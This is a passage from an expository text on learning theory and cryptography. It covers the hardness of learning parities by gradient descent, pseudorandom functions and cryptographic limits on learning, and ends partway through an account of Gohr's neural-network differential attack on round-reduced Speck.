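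Real training also uses a finite set of examples. Over $N$ random examples, two parities typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt N$, not zero. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended the hardness result to this setting. Their barrier is exponential only when the number of examples is exponential. With a realistic, polynomial number of examples, their theorem rules out learning parity only within a certain polynomial number of steps. They comment that it is odd for a problem to look harder with more data, but more data brings the correlations between parities closer to zero.

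### Statistical queries

The general theory behind the bound dates from the 1990s, when Michael Kearns proposed a restricted kind of learner as a way to design learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. The learner has no access to individual examples. It can only query how often labelled examples have some property, and each answer is accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. Averaging over roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples is enough to answer such a statistical query. A gradient is also a list of averages over examples, so gradient descent with large batches is close to a learner of this kind.

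Suppose the learner asks how often the first bit and the output are both 1. For a parity function, the answer is ½ if the secret set contains only the first position, 0 if the set is empty, and ¼ otherwise. An answer of ¼ therefore rules out only two secrets and leaves $2^n-2$ possible.

A theorem that Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst and others proved in 1994 generalises this. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, a survey of the subject, gives it in the following form. If a family contains $d$ functions that are almost uncorrelated with each other, then a learner whose tolerance is never finer than $\tau$ needs at least

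$$\frac{d\,\tau^2-1}{2}$$

queries to learn the family even slightly better than chance. For 128-bit parities, take $\tau=2^{-20}$, which means averaging over about a trillion examples for each query. The learner then needs at least $2^{87}$ queries, which is out of the question.

For 30-bit parities with $\tau=0.001$, the formula gives a lower bound of only about 540 queries. The derivative for each weight counts as a separate query, so even a small network makes thousands at every step. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning a 30-bit parity. The failure at that size is an experimental finding, though the gradient bound makes it unsurprising.

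### Solving the equations

None of this makes parities hard to learn. Every example is a linear equation in the bits of the secret, and one can solve a set of linear equations by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school of adding equations together until the unknowns separate. Take three bits and suppose the examples are 110 with output 1, 011 with output 1, and 111 with output 0. Modulo 2, they give

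$$s_1+s_2=1,\qquad s_2+s_3=1,\qquad s_1+s_2+s_3=0.$$

Adding the first equation to the third gives $s_3=1$. The second equation then gives $s_2=0$, and the first gives $s_1=1$. The secret set consists of positions 1 and 3, so the learner can predict all eight outputs.

For 128 bits, this takes 128 independent equations, which a few more than 128 random examples will supply. Solving them takes roughly $128^3$, or two million, steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. By the estimate in the table, gradient descent would need $3.4\times10^{38}$ examples for each step. So the bound describes a weakness of gradient descent on a problem that is easy for another method. The same algebra would break a cipher made only of XORs, which is one reason designers include nonlinear parts such as the S-box of AES.

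Elimination combines many examples algebraically, whereas a statistical query is about one example at a time. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2003), proved that queries about small groups of examples, up to a size of about $\log n$, would not let a learner do essentially better. Elimination also relies on individual examples, which averages smooth out, but this can't be the whole explanation for its advantage. Efficient methods exist for learning parities with differential privacy, which means that changing any one example hardly changes the distribution of results. Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), gave an efficient method that usually produces exactly the same answer from two fresh sets of data, provided both runs use the same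 internal random choices. These methods also combine many examples algebraically.

#### What noise changes

Elimination breaks down if some labels are wrong. Suppose each label is flipped with probability $\eta$. Blum and colleagues show that the sum of $r$ labels is then correct with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2\eta)^r .$$

This is the same formula as for XORed arbiter circuits, with examples in place of circuits. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum of two labels is right 62.5% of the time. In a 128-bit problem, elimination typically adds about 64 equations to isolate one bit of the secret, and the probability that the result is right exceeds one half by less than $10^{-19}$.

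One way round this is to try all $2^n$ secrets and keep the one that fits best, which needs few examples but takes far too long. Blum and colleagues found a faster method, which collects a huge number of examples so that each useful combination needs only a few of them. Its running time and number of examples both grow as $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is still nearly exponential. According to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2024), no known algorithm improves on this growth rate, and several cryptographic schemes rest on the assumption that noisy parity is hard. LWE is a related problem that works modulo a larger number.

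Noise removes most of the difference between gradient descent and other methods. It hardly affects statistical queries, because wrong labels only shrink the averages by a known factor. Kearns proved that anything that can be learned efficiently with statistical queries can also be learned efficiently from noisy labels. But statistical queries can't learn parities efficiently even without noise, and nobody knows an efficient method of any kind for learning them with noise. A network's failure on a noisy parity of 128 random bits is therefore little evidence about networks in particular.

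### Networks that do learn parities

The bound applies to gradients averaged over all inputs, or over very large batches. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent using a single example per step can train a neural network to learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, with nearly the same accuracy. This includes parities, and the result still holds with a small amount of noise in the weights.

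Abbe and Sandon's construction turns the network into a computer. One part does ordinary computation, and another is arranged so that a gradient step changes chosen weights in a controlled way, which lets the weights serve as memory. Trained one example at a time, such a network can carry out Gaussian elimination. The designer in effect supplies the algorithm by setting the starting weights, but doesn't need to know the secret. They don't recommend this as a practical method. Still, the result refutes the claim that no network trained by gradient descent can learn parities, so any impossibility theorem has to exclude such designs or restrict the training.

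Abbe and Sandon also proved that no network of polynomial size learns parities, whatever its starting weights, if training uses the full gradient with a little random noise added. The theorem covers up to $2^{n/10}$ steps and noise with a variance as small as $2^{-n/10}$. It holds for sufficiently large $n$, but its constants are weak at cryptographic sizes. For $n=128$, $2^{n/10}$ is about 7,100 steps, fewer than many real training runs take.

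#### Parities of a few bits

Ordinary networks can learn a parity if the secret set is small. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three positions out of 30, so under the bound the part of the gradient that depends on the secret can be as large as about 1.6% of $G$. The limit falls to 0.003% if the set can contain any number of the 30 positions.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested 15 configurations of ordinary and specially designed networks on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with secret sets of two, three and four positions. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration solved every case within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. For strings of $n$ bits and secret sets of $k$ positions, the number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$, close to the limit for statistical queries. It grew somewhat faster on longer strings.

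In most runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then shot up. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that the network was not searching at random during that time, unlike May's hill climber on the plain. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but this never happened in a million runs. When they repeated a run from the same starting weights with different examples, it took about as long as before, so the time depended mainly on the starting weights.

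Their explanation is that the average gradient is slightly different for weights attached to the relevant bits. Each step enlarges this difference a little, but the output stays near chance until the difference is large. For an idealised network, they proved that the error stays above 49% for almost all of training, even though the weights steadily approach the solution.

Gradient descent over weights makes gradual progress on a parity, even though a search over secrets gets no signal from a partly correct guess. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that a network has no signal to learn from. An experimenter who stops early might record a failure on a problem that the network was about to solve.

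This works only for small sets. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which proposes a change to the training rule meant to shorten the long delay, tests somewhat larger cases, with secret sets of two positions out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. Each case has between 80,000 and 230,000 possible secrets, whereas an attacker looking for 64 positions out of 128 would face about $2.4\times10^{37}$. If the labels are noisy, no known method does much better than the networks. Bshouty and Haddad report that all published algorithms for noisy parities of $k$ positions take about $n^{ck}$ steps, for some constant $c$ below 1.

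#### One fixed secret

The bound averages over secrets, so a particular parity could still be easy to learn. For any given secret, a learner that always outputs the matching parity function succeeds trivially. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network that reads its input one bit at a time can learn the parity of the whole string. But standard networks fail on that function too, and neither the bound nor the statistical-query theorem explains why.

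Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved it for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random starting weights of the usual kind, and gradient descent with some added random noise. In such a network, the size of the gradient depends on how well the parity correlates with a unit that switches on when a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. They show that for random weights the average square of this correlation is less than

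$$6\,e^{-|S|/4},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of positions in the secret set. For the parity of 128 bits, this is below $10^{-13}$. Some weights would give a much larger gradient, but a random start is very unlikely to be near them, so training becomes little more than a random walk.

The constants in this theorem, like those in the theorem about full gradients, make it conservative. For a network with 1,000 units and 2,000 inputs, trained for 10,000 steps with noise of standard deviation 0.01, the theorem applies only to sets of more than about 1,160 positions. In experiments, training fails on much smaller sets, so the theorem probably identifies the right cause but doesn't predict the size at which failure begins. It also covers only a simplified loss that rewards agreement with the target, although Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result with squared error for a single unit.

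#### Showing the steps

Networks do much better on large parities if the training data include intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already tested this with sets of small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The task was to say whether the number of upward lines was odd or even. A network trained on both the final answer and the correct slope for each image learned quickly, while one trained only on the final answer took far longer and made no progress as the number of images per set grew.

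Kim and Suzuki split a parity into a tree of two-bit XORs. For example, the parity of four bits is the XOR of the first two, XORed with the XOR of the other two. They trained a one-layer transformer on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with 32 positions in the secret set. It did no better than chance when given only the final answer, but the same design solved the problem when also given the correct value of every intermediate XOR. They also proved that a single gradient step is enough with a carefully chosen learning rate.

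The difference comes from the number of candidates. Without the intermediate values, the network has to find the right 32 positions out of 64, and there are about $1.8\times10^{18}$ ways to choose them. With them, it only has to find which two bits go into each XOR, from at most a few thousand pairs. The experimenters gave both the successful and the failed versions of the transformer a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their XOR, so each version only had to learn which bits to combine.

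In later work, the network needs less help once it has learned. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Huang, Zhu and colleagues start with all the intermediate values and remove them one level of the tree at a time. For a set of 32 positions this takes five stages, after which the transformer gives the answer directly. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a similar schedule for gradually shortening the written steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), only some of the training examples include the steps, and reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correct results.

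Intermediate steps can help even with noise. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) considers noisy traces that build up the parity one position at a time, in an order that may differ between examples. Together, these traces are enough to learn the function, although researchers believe that learning it from noisy final answers alone is infeasible.

In cryptanalysis, an attacker can run a cipher under keys they choose and record all the intermediate values. But for the key they are trying to recover, they see only the plaintext and ciphertext, unless the device leaks intermediate values, as in the side-channel attacks on AES.

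### From parities to ciphers

Let $f_k(x)$ be one output bit of a cipher, written as +1 or −1, for key $k$ and plaintext $x$. If the cipher is strong, the functions for two different keys should agree on about half of all plaintexts. Any noticeable correlation would give an attacker a distinguisher, because they could encrypt the same plaintexts under a key of their own and check how often the two outputs agree.

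These functions aren't exactly uncorrelated, as parities are. Abbe and Sandon's theory allows for this by using an average that they call cross-predictability:

$$\mathrm{CP}=\mathbb{E}_{k,k'}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[f_k(x)\,f_{k'}(x)\bigr]\Bigr)^2 .$$

If the cipher behaves like a random one with $\kappa$-bit keys and $b$-bit blocks, two random keys are the same with probability $2^{-\kappa}$, and otherwise the squared correlation is about $2^{-b}$. CP is then roughly $2^{-\kappa}+2^{-b}$, which is $2^{-127}$ for AES-128 and about $2^{-32}$ for Speck32/64, where the blocks are shorter. The gradient for imitating a bit of AES should therefore depend on the key about as weakly as the gradient for a 128-bit parity depends on its secret. This gives a network trained by averaging over raw plaintext-ciphertext pairs almost no information about the key.

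How much of this is proved for realistic training? Abbe and Sandon's theorem limits the network's accuracy to

$$\tfrac12+\frac{J}{\sigma}\Bigl(\frac1m+\mathrm{CP}\Bigr)^{1/4},$$

where $m$ is the batch size, $\sigma$ is the amount of random noise added to the weights at each step, and $J$ is the total length of the gradient steps that the network would take on random labels. With batches of a million, the last factor is about 0.03, however small CP is. $J$ is normally many times larger than $\sigma$, so the limit comes out above 100% and excludes nothing. The theorem has force only for enormous batches. For ordinary ones, the case rests on the size of the signal and on the experimental finding that standard networks don't exploit individual examples as Abbe and Sandon's special network does.

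The argument may help to explain the failures on three rounds of DES and Speck, whose output is far from random. In three-round DES, nearly correct keys do give partly correct output, but they are a tiny minority, and cross-predictability averages over all pairs of keys. If typical pairs of keys give almost uncorrelated outputs, the gradient will hardly depend on the key, even though the cipher is weak. This is only a guess, because one would have to measure those correlations for each shortened cipher.

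An attacker who knows the design can avoid the argument by reducing the number of candidates. If a calculation involves only one byte of the key, there are 256 candidates, and the bound allows the key-dependent part of the gradient to be as large as $G/16$. Attacks that use a chip's power use to recover the key one byte at a time do this.

The bound limits only how far the gradient varies from key to key around its average. The average gradient can still lead a network towards a bias that holds under every key, which is enough for a distinguisher. The bound also doesn't apply to training on many keys to output the key itself, because the target is then one fixed function. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem about fixed targets doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only parities.

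The bound also does not apply to a language model that identifies a linear part in a cipher's specification and writes a program to solve the equations by elimination.

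## What cryptography itself proves about learning

Gaussian elimination solves parities that gradient descent can't learn, so a theorem about gradient descent doesn't rule out other methods. People who say that learning a cipher is provably impossible are usually relying on a broader theorem that covers every efficient method. Its proof relies on the fact that anyone who can predict a cipher's output can also tell the cipher from a random function.

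### From a learner to a distinguisher

Suppose a program takes plaintexts, each paired with one bit of its ciphertext, and returns a predictor $h$. Whatever the key, $h$ gives the right bit for a new plaintext with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. The program can be a neural network or anything else that finishes in a feasible time. A tester gets a sealed box containing either the cipher with a random secret key or a truly random function, and must work out which by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs.

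1. The tester asks for the outputs that the program needs as examples, and runs the program on them to get $h$.
2. The tester picks $m$ fresh inputs, which were not among the examples, and compares $h$'s predictions with the true outputs.
3. If the share of correct predictions is above $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$, the tester answers "cipher", and otherwise "random function".

If the box contains a random function, each new output is a coin toss independent of the examples, so the predictor is right half the time, however good it is. If the box contains the cipher, the predictor is right with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$.

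An advantage of 0.01 means being right 51% of the time. With 40,000 fresh inputs, the tester should see about 20,000 correct predictions for a random function and 20,400 for the cipher. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{m}/2=100$, so the cut-off of 20,200 is two standard deviations from each, and the tester is wrong about 2% of the time. With 100,000 inputs, the tester is wrong less than once in a thousand times. For a cut-off that is $z$ standard deviations away, the number of fresh inputs is

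$$m=\left(\frac{z}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 .$$

Detecting an advantage of 0.1 at two standard deviations takes only 400 inputs, and detecting one of 0.001 takes four million. These are small amounts of data, since 40,000 AES blocks take up 640 kilobytes. The proof needs only one fresh input. A tester who answers "cipher" whenever the prediction for that input is right will give that answer 51% of the time for the cipher and 50% of the time for a random function, an advantage of 0.01.

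Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, stresses that the argument works for any kind of predictor, as long as the predictor runs quickly. Without this condition, a program could return a predictor that finds the key by trying every one and then encrypts with it. The argument also holds if the program chooses its own examples, because the tester can pass the program's requests on to the box.

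### Functions that no efficient program can learn

The idea of an unpredictable program predates the theorem. In 1950 Alan Turing described a small program on a Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another. He wrote that he "would defy anyone to learn from these replies" enough to predict the reply to an untried number.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, formalized this kind of challenge by defining what are now called pseudorandom functions. They showed how to build one from a simpler generator, which stretches a random string of $k$ bits into $2k$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Their function works like a binary tree with the key at its root. The generator turns the key into two strings, one for the left branch and one for the right, and repeats this for each new string. Each input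 bit selects a branch, 0 for left and 1 for right, and the string at the end of the path is the output. For a 128-bit input, the tree has $2^{128}$ endpoints, but reaching any one of them takes only 128 uses of the generator.

The proof that the function is pseudorandom replaces the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time. After 128 replacements the function is completely random. If a tester could tell the first version from the last with an advantage of 0.01, it would have to tell at least one pair of neighbouring versions apart with an advantage of at least $0.01/128$, or about 0.00008. That would be enough to tell the generator's output from random bits. The generator requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. So if one-way functions exist, there are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient program can learn from examples.

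The 1986 journal version of *How to Construct Random Functions* also contains the converse, that whoever can distinguish can learn, at least a little. The learner asks for some outputs and then picks a new input as its "exam". It receives the true output for that input and a random string, in random order, and has to say which is which. Goldreich and colleagues proved that a family of functions is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient learner passes this exam noticeably more than half the time. A tester who makes $P$ queries and has an advantage $a$ yields a learner that passes with probability at least

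$$\tfrac12+\frac{a}{2P}.$$

With 1,000 queries and an advantage of 0.5, this is 50.025%. The learner is still very far from imitating the cipher, but in this weak sense distinguishing and learning are the same problem.

At about the same time, *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) started the mathematical study of efficient learning. A class of functions is learnable in Valiant's sense if an efficient program can, with high probability, use examples of any function in the class to find a rule that is nearly always right. Valiant proved that three classes of simple logical expressions are learnable, and used cryptography as evidence of the limits of learning. An encryption function is not learnable if nobody can feasibly work it out, even approximately, from its values at chosen inputs. Valiant described the two conditions as equivalent, and called the evidence from cryptography "circumstantial".

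The obstacle is computation, not a lack of data. Servedio notes that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any function computed by a polynomial-size circuit, if the learner may take exponential time. The earlier calculation that two known blocks almost certainly determine an AES-128 key is a special case of this.

### Small networks that are hard to learn

The early results concerned circuits of any design, which left open whether simpler functions could all be learned. In 1989, Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* showed that some very restricted classes of functions cannot be learned if standard assumptions about RSA or factoring are right. Kearns and Valiant reached this result by treating an eavesdropper as a learner.

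In RSA, anyone can encrypt a number $x$ as $y=x^e \bmod N$, where $N$ and $e$ are public. Decrypting $y$ means computing $y^d \bmod N$ with a secret exponent $d$. By encrypting numbers of their choice, an eavesdropper can make as many training examples for the decryption function as they like, each a ciphertext paired with its decryption. If an efficient program could learn decryption from these examples, the eavesdropper could read other people's messages.

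Raising a number to a large power takes a long chain of multiplications, which is too much for a simple circuit. Kearns and Valiant got round this by moving most of the work into the input. Each example lists $y, y^2, y^4, y^8$ and so on, all modulo $N$, which anyone can compute without the secret. Take $N=55$ and $e=3$, for which $d=27=16+8+2+1$. The ciphertext 8 then decrypts as

$$8^{27}=8^1\cdot 8^2\cdot 8^8\cdot 8^{16}\equiv 8\cdot 9\cdot 16\cdot 36\equiv 2 \pmod{55},$$

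which is right, because $2^3=8$. The secret is now a choice of which numbers on the list to multiply, much as the secret of a parity function is a choice of which bits to add. The learner only has to predict the last bit of the result. By an earlier theorem, anyone who could do even that slightly better than chance could decrypt the whole number.

A circuit with few layers can do the remaining multiplication. Kearns and Valiant concluded that no efficient program can learn logical formulas, finite automata (machines with a limited number of states that read their input one symbol at a time), or threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. Each unit in a threshold circuit outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. Kearns and Valiant describe such circuits as "a form of simplified neural networks".

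In this theorem, neural networks are the functions to be learned, and the learner can be any efficient program, not just a neural network. So there are functions that a small network could compute but that no efficient training method would find from examples. The hand-built network for AES probably computes one of them.

Their result is also limited to unusual inputs. The lists of powers make up a tiny share of all possible bit strings, and a learner might do well on more ordinary data. Kharitonov, in *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993), called such distributions of examples "unnatural" and proved similar results for uniformly random inputs. The proof uses a generator that repeatedly squares a number modulo $N$ and outputs the last bit each time. With $N=77$ and a starting value of 4, the numbers are 4, 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again, so the bits 0, 0, 1, 1 repeat.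 For a large $N$, predicting the bits is as hard as factoring $N$.

Kharitonov's learner sees the bits at random, known positions in the generator's sequence and has to predict the bit at a new position. The generator's security proof covered only consecutive bits, and a random position could be extremely far along. Kharitonov therefore made each function repeat a stretch of the sequence that is longer than the learner has time to read. The learner then usually faces a bit it has not seen, and predicting it would break the generator. The result covers formulas and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, and it holds even if the learner can choose its examples and only has to do slightly better than guessing.

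Random inputs make some functions easier to learn. An algorithm from 1989 learns circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR units by measuring how well the target correlates with parities of a few bits. It takes longer than polynomial time, but far less than exponential. Kharitonov showed that, under a stronger assumption about factoring, no method can do much better. Servedio reports that Moni Naor and Omer Reingold later proved that small threshold circuits of only five layers can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring is hard, which makes these networks hard to learn too. Large quantum computers could factor efficiently, but Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov obtained similar hardness results from lattice problems.

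### Secret keys and target functions

Rivest reviewed this work in his 1991 talk and extended the analogy between secret keys and unknown functions to other concepts in cryptography and machine learning.

| Cryptanalysis | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Secret key | Target function |
| Set of possible keys | Class of possible target functions |
| Known-plaintext attack | Learning from random examples |
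| Chosen-plaintext attack | Learning by asking for outputs at chosen inputs |
| Unicity distance (the amount of ciphertext that determines the key) | Number of examples needed |

The last row comes from Claude Shannon, who estimated the unicity distance by dividing the key size in bits by the redundancy of the language. Rivest puts the redundancy of English at about 2.3 bits per letter, so a substitution cipher with an 88-bit key has a unicity distance of about 38 letters. This is consistent with the trouble Shen and Smith's transformer had on passages of fewer than 30 characters.

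Rivest also thought that learning algorithms might be useful for attacks. One kind of cipher encrypts each message bit by XORing it with $f$(the last $n$ bits of ciphertext), where $f$ is a secret function. Anyone who knows some of the plaintext can calculate values of $f$ and use them as training examples. A learner that predicted $f$ correctly 99% of the time could decrypt 99% of the message, so an approximation would be good enough here. Designers should therefore avoid functions from classes that are known to be learnable. Rivest said that this was speculation and that nobody had tested the attacks.

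Proofs that learning is hard had not helped cryptographers. Rivest explained that most of these proofs start from a cryptographic assumption, so they can't make a cipher more trustworthy.

### What the theorem says about a real cipher

The theorem shows that no efficient program can learn AES if AES is pseudorandom, but whether AES is pseudorandom is what cryptanalysts are trying to find out. This is the main problem with using the theorem against neural networks. By the converse theorem, "AES is pseudorandom" and "no efficient program can learn AES" are almost the same claim. If someone trained a network that predicted a bit of AES's output with 51% accuracy, this would show that AES is not pseudorandom, and the theorem would be no evidence that they had made a mistake.

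There is better reason to believe that the tree-shaped function is secure than that AES is, because a proof derives the function's security from that of a simpler generator. The functions of Kearns and Valiant and of Kharitonov likewise rest on the difficulty of problems such as factoring, which mathematicians had studied for other reasons. AES has no such proof, and its record of surviving attacks is good evidence mainly about the methods people have tried. To conclude that a new method will fail too, one has to assume that AES is secure against all methods.

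An unconditional proof that ciphers are unlearnable would be extremely hard to find, because it would also have to prove that P and NP differ. Servedio points out that if P equals NP, which roughly means that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then polynomial-size circuits are efficiently learnable. For a cipher, it is easy to check whether a key fits the known plaintexts and ciphertexts, so it would then also be easy to find one that does.

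The theorem covers every efficient method, so it also gives no reason to single out neural networks. The results on parities do separate gradient descent from other methods, but they have little bearing on how secure any cipher is. Even together, the two kinds of theorem don't prove that networks are especially bad at breaking AES or that AES is unbreakable, though people sometimes cite them as if they proved both.

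#### Fixed key sizes and unusual keys

The theorem is about families of functions whose keys can be arbitrarily long, whereas AES has only three key sizes. Trying all $2^{128}$ keys takes a fixed number of steps, so a limit on how fast the running time grows with key length doesn't even rule out brute force. Counting steps and examples explicitly fixes this. If a learner takes $t$ steps and $q$ examples to reach an accuracy of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, the tester needs $q+1$ queries and hardly more than $t$ steps for an advantage of $\varepsilon$. Suppose that nobody can distinguish AES from a random function with an advantage of 0.01 in fewer than $2^{80}$ steps. Then nobody can learn to predict a bit of its output with 51% accuracy in appreciably fewer steps either. This version is meaningful for a real cipher, but its conclusion still depends entirely on the assumption about AES.

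The advantage is also an average over random keys. If a learner predicted perfectly for one key in $2^{64}$ and guessed for all the others, its average advantage would be $2^{-65}$, which is too small for the theorem to rule out. The theorem also doesn't cover users who choose their keys badly. The results So obtained with keys made of text would therefore not contradict the theorem, even if full Speck32/64 were pseudorandom.

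#### Shortened ciphers

If cryptanalysts can already distinguish a shortened cipher from random, the assumption is false for that cipher and the theorem doesn't apply. The converse shows that some learning is then possible, because a practical distinguisher can be turned into a learner that passes the exam slightly more often than chance. But that learner has the distinguisher built in, and the proof gives no reason to think gradient descent would find anything similar.

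#### Leaked information

*Pseudorandom Functions*, a 2017 survey, describes the definition as a model of an attacker who probes a system's "input/output behavior". The definition therefore doesn't cover side-channel attacks, such as those on chips that run AES.

Intermediate values also make some functions other than parities easier to learn. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* describes a single threshold unit that repeatedly reads the last $d$ bits of a string and appends one new bit. The final bit is the answer. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can predict it from inputs and answers alone, although about $d^2$ examples contain enough information. Learning becomes easy if the examples also include every intermediate bit, because the learner then only has to find the weights of one unit. It can become hard again if the intermediate bits come from two different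 units that always give the same answer, and it is hard to work out which unit handles which inputs.

#### Knowledge of the design

The definition of a pseudorandom function already allows the attacker to know the algorithm. If AES is pseudorandom, an attack program that a language model writes after reading the specification will fail as surely as a network trained on ciphertext. But the theorem can't show whether a particular design has a flaw. It also counts only the work of running an attack, not the work of finding it. A cipher that a program can break in two minutes is not pseudorandom, even if nobody has written that program yet and doing so would take ten years of research. For a new or little-studied scheme, the theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that a model reasoning about the design will fail.

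#### No way round a secure cipher

The theorem does rule out learning to predict a secure cipher's output from examples, because successful learning would itself break the cipher. This makes extraordinary claims easy to check. Anyone who claims that a network predicts a bit of full AES with 60% accuracy is claiming that AES is broken, and 400 fresh blocks would be enough for a first test. Testing Alani's claim that networks could decrypt full DES would have taken even fewer blocks. A random guess at a 64-bit block is right on average once in $2^{64}$ tries, so one correct decryption of a fresh random block would have been overwhelming evidence.

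## Neural networks inside attacks on shortened ciphers

The theorem about pseudorandom functions does not cover a cipher whose output has a detectable bias, and many shortened ciphers have one. Differential cryptanalysis is a standard way to find it. The attacker encrypts pairs of plaintexts that differ in chosen bits and looks at how the two ciphertexts differ. With a shortened cipher, some differences are much more common than others, whereas with a random permutation every possible difference would be about equally likely.

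Attackers study differences because XORing the same key into both members of a pair doesn't change their difference:

$$(x\oplus k)\oplus(x'\oplus k)=x\oplus x'.$$

They can therefore follow a difference through this step without knowing the key. Addition is less predictable because of carries. The numbers 4 and 5 differ only in their lowest bit. If one adds 2 to each, the results are 6 and 7, which again differ only in the lowest bit. If one adds 3, the results are 7 and 8, or 0111 and 1000 in binary, which differ in all four bits. Since the attacker doesn't know the values inside the cipher, each outcome has only a probability. For a function $f$ on $b$-bit blocks, the probability that an input difference $\Delta x$ leads to an output difference $\Delta y$ is

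$$P(\Delta x\to\Delta y)=\frac{\#\{x: f(x)\oplus f(x\oplus\Delta x)=\Delta y\}}{2^b}.$$

Speck32/64 splits its block into two 16-bit words, and each round rotates them, adds them and XORs in a round key. When two plaintexts differ in one particular bit of the left word, Gerault shows in *AI VS Cryptanalysts* that the first rotation moves this bit to the top of the word, where any carry is discarded. The difference after one round is therefore certain. The most likely path from there has probability 1/2 after two rounds, 1/8 after three and 1/128 after four. Rossi (2024), in *Automatic differential cryptanalysis of symmetric ciphers*, gives $2^{-13}$ after five rounds and $2^{-20}$ after six. In random data, any particular 32-bit difference has a probability of $2^{-32}$, so the difference after six rounds is about 4,000 times more likely than it would be by chance, but an attacker needs about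 a million pairs to see it once.

### Gohr's attack on Speck

In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, a talk about the attack, Gohr (2019) quoted the end of Schneier's paragraph and then presented a result that didn't fit it. Gohr had trained a network to tell whether a pair of Speck ciphertexts came from plaintexts with the single-bit difference described above or from unrelated plaintexts. Half the training pairs were of each kind. Each pair was encrypted under its own random key, so an attacker could generate the data without any access to the target. Generating a few million pairs took seconds, and training a network on five to seven rounds of Speck took minutes on one graphics card.

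Gohr compared the network with a strong conventional test, a full table of how likely each of the $2^{32}$ output differences is. The test classifies a pair as related if its difference is more common than it would be in random data. If $P_r(\delta)$ is the probability of difference $\delta$ after $r$ rounds, the best accuracy that anyone can get from the difference alone is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14\sum_{\delta}\bigl|P_r(\delta)-2^{-32}\bigr|.$$

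Gohr's code repository, *deep speck*, puts the cost of computing the table at about 300 processor-days and 70 GB of memory. The network had only about 100,000 adjustable numbers, yet it did slightly better:

| Rounds of Speck32/64 | Accuracy of the difference table | Accuracy of the network | Advantage of the network | Pairs needed to recognise the cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 0.86 | about 6 |
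| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0.58 | about 13 |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 0.23 | about 75 |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 0.03 | about 5,100 |

The advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, because half of the pairs are random. The last column is $(2/\mathrm{Adv})^2$, the earlier formula for a cut-off two standard deviations away. The bias fades faster with each round. The advantage falls by a third from five rounds to six, and by almost nine tenths from seven to eight. The network's lead at eight rounds is only 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.1.

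A network that started from random weights learned nothing from eight rounds, although the difference table shows that there was a bias to find. Gohr got past this by training in stages, beginning with an easier task. Rossi and colleagues later found a simpler way. They trained the network on five rounds and then retrained it on six, seven and eight, which worked in all ten runs with a suitable version of gradient descent. Tao and Barkeshli found the same with large number generators, which a transformer learned much more easily after training on smaller ones. In both cases, direct training failed because learning was hard to start, not because the data lacked structure.

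#### From a bias to a key

A distinguisher for $r$ rounds can help recover the key of the next round. The cryptanalyst guesses that round key, undoes the round and checks whether the result looks like the output of $r$ rounds. Gohr compared the network with the difference table in such an attack on nine rounds, using 64 pairs of chosen plaintexts. Over 1,000 trials, the network ranked the right key first among the 65,536 possible round keys 35.8% of the time, compared with 13% for the table.

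Gohr found that wrong round keys get different scores, so May's needle argument, which implies that they all score alike, does not apply here. Undoing one round with a slightly wrong key leaves part of the pair's structure intact, so the network's score gives some information about which key bits are likely to be wrong. Gohr's search used this information to choose which keys to try next, and needed millions of times fewer trial decryptions than the previous best attack.

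The full attack broke eleven rounds of Speck in an average of 15 minutes on a single processor thread. Gohr equates this to about $2^{38}$ encryptions, compared with $2^{46}$ for a 2014 attack by Itai Dinur that used a similar amount of data. Unlike Gohr's attack, Dinur's relied on how Speck derives its round keys from the main key.

#### Why this worked when imitation had failed

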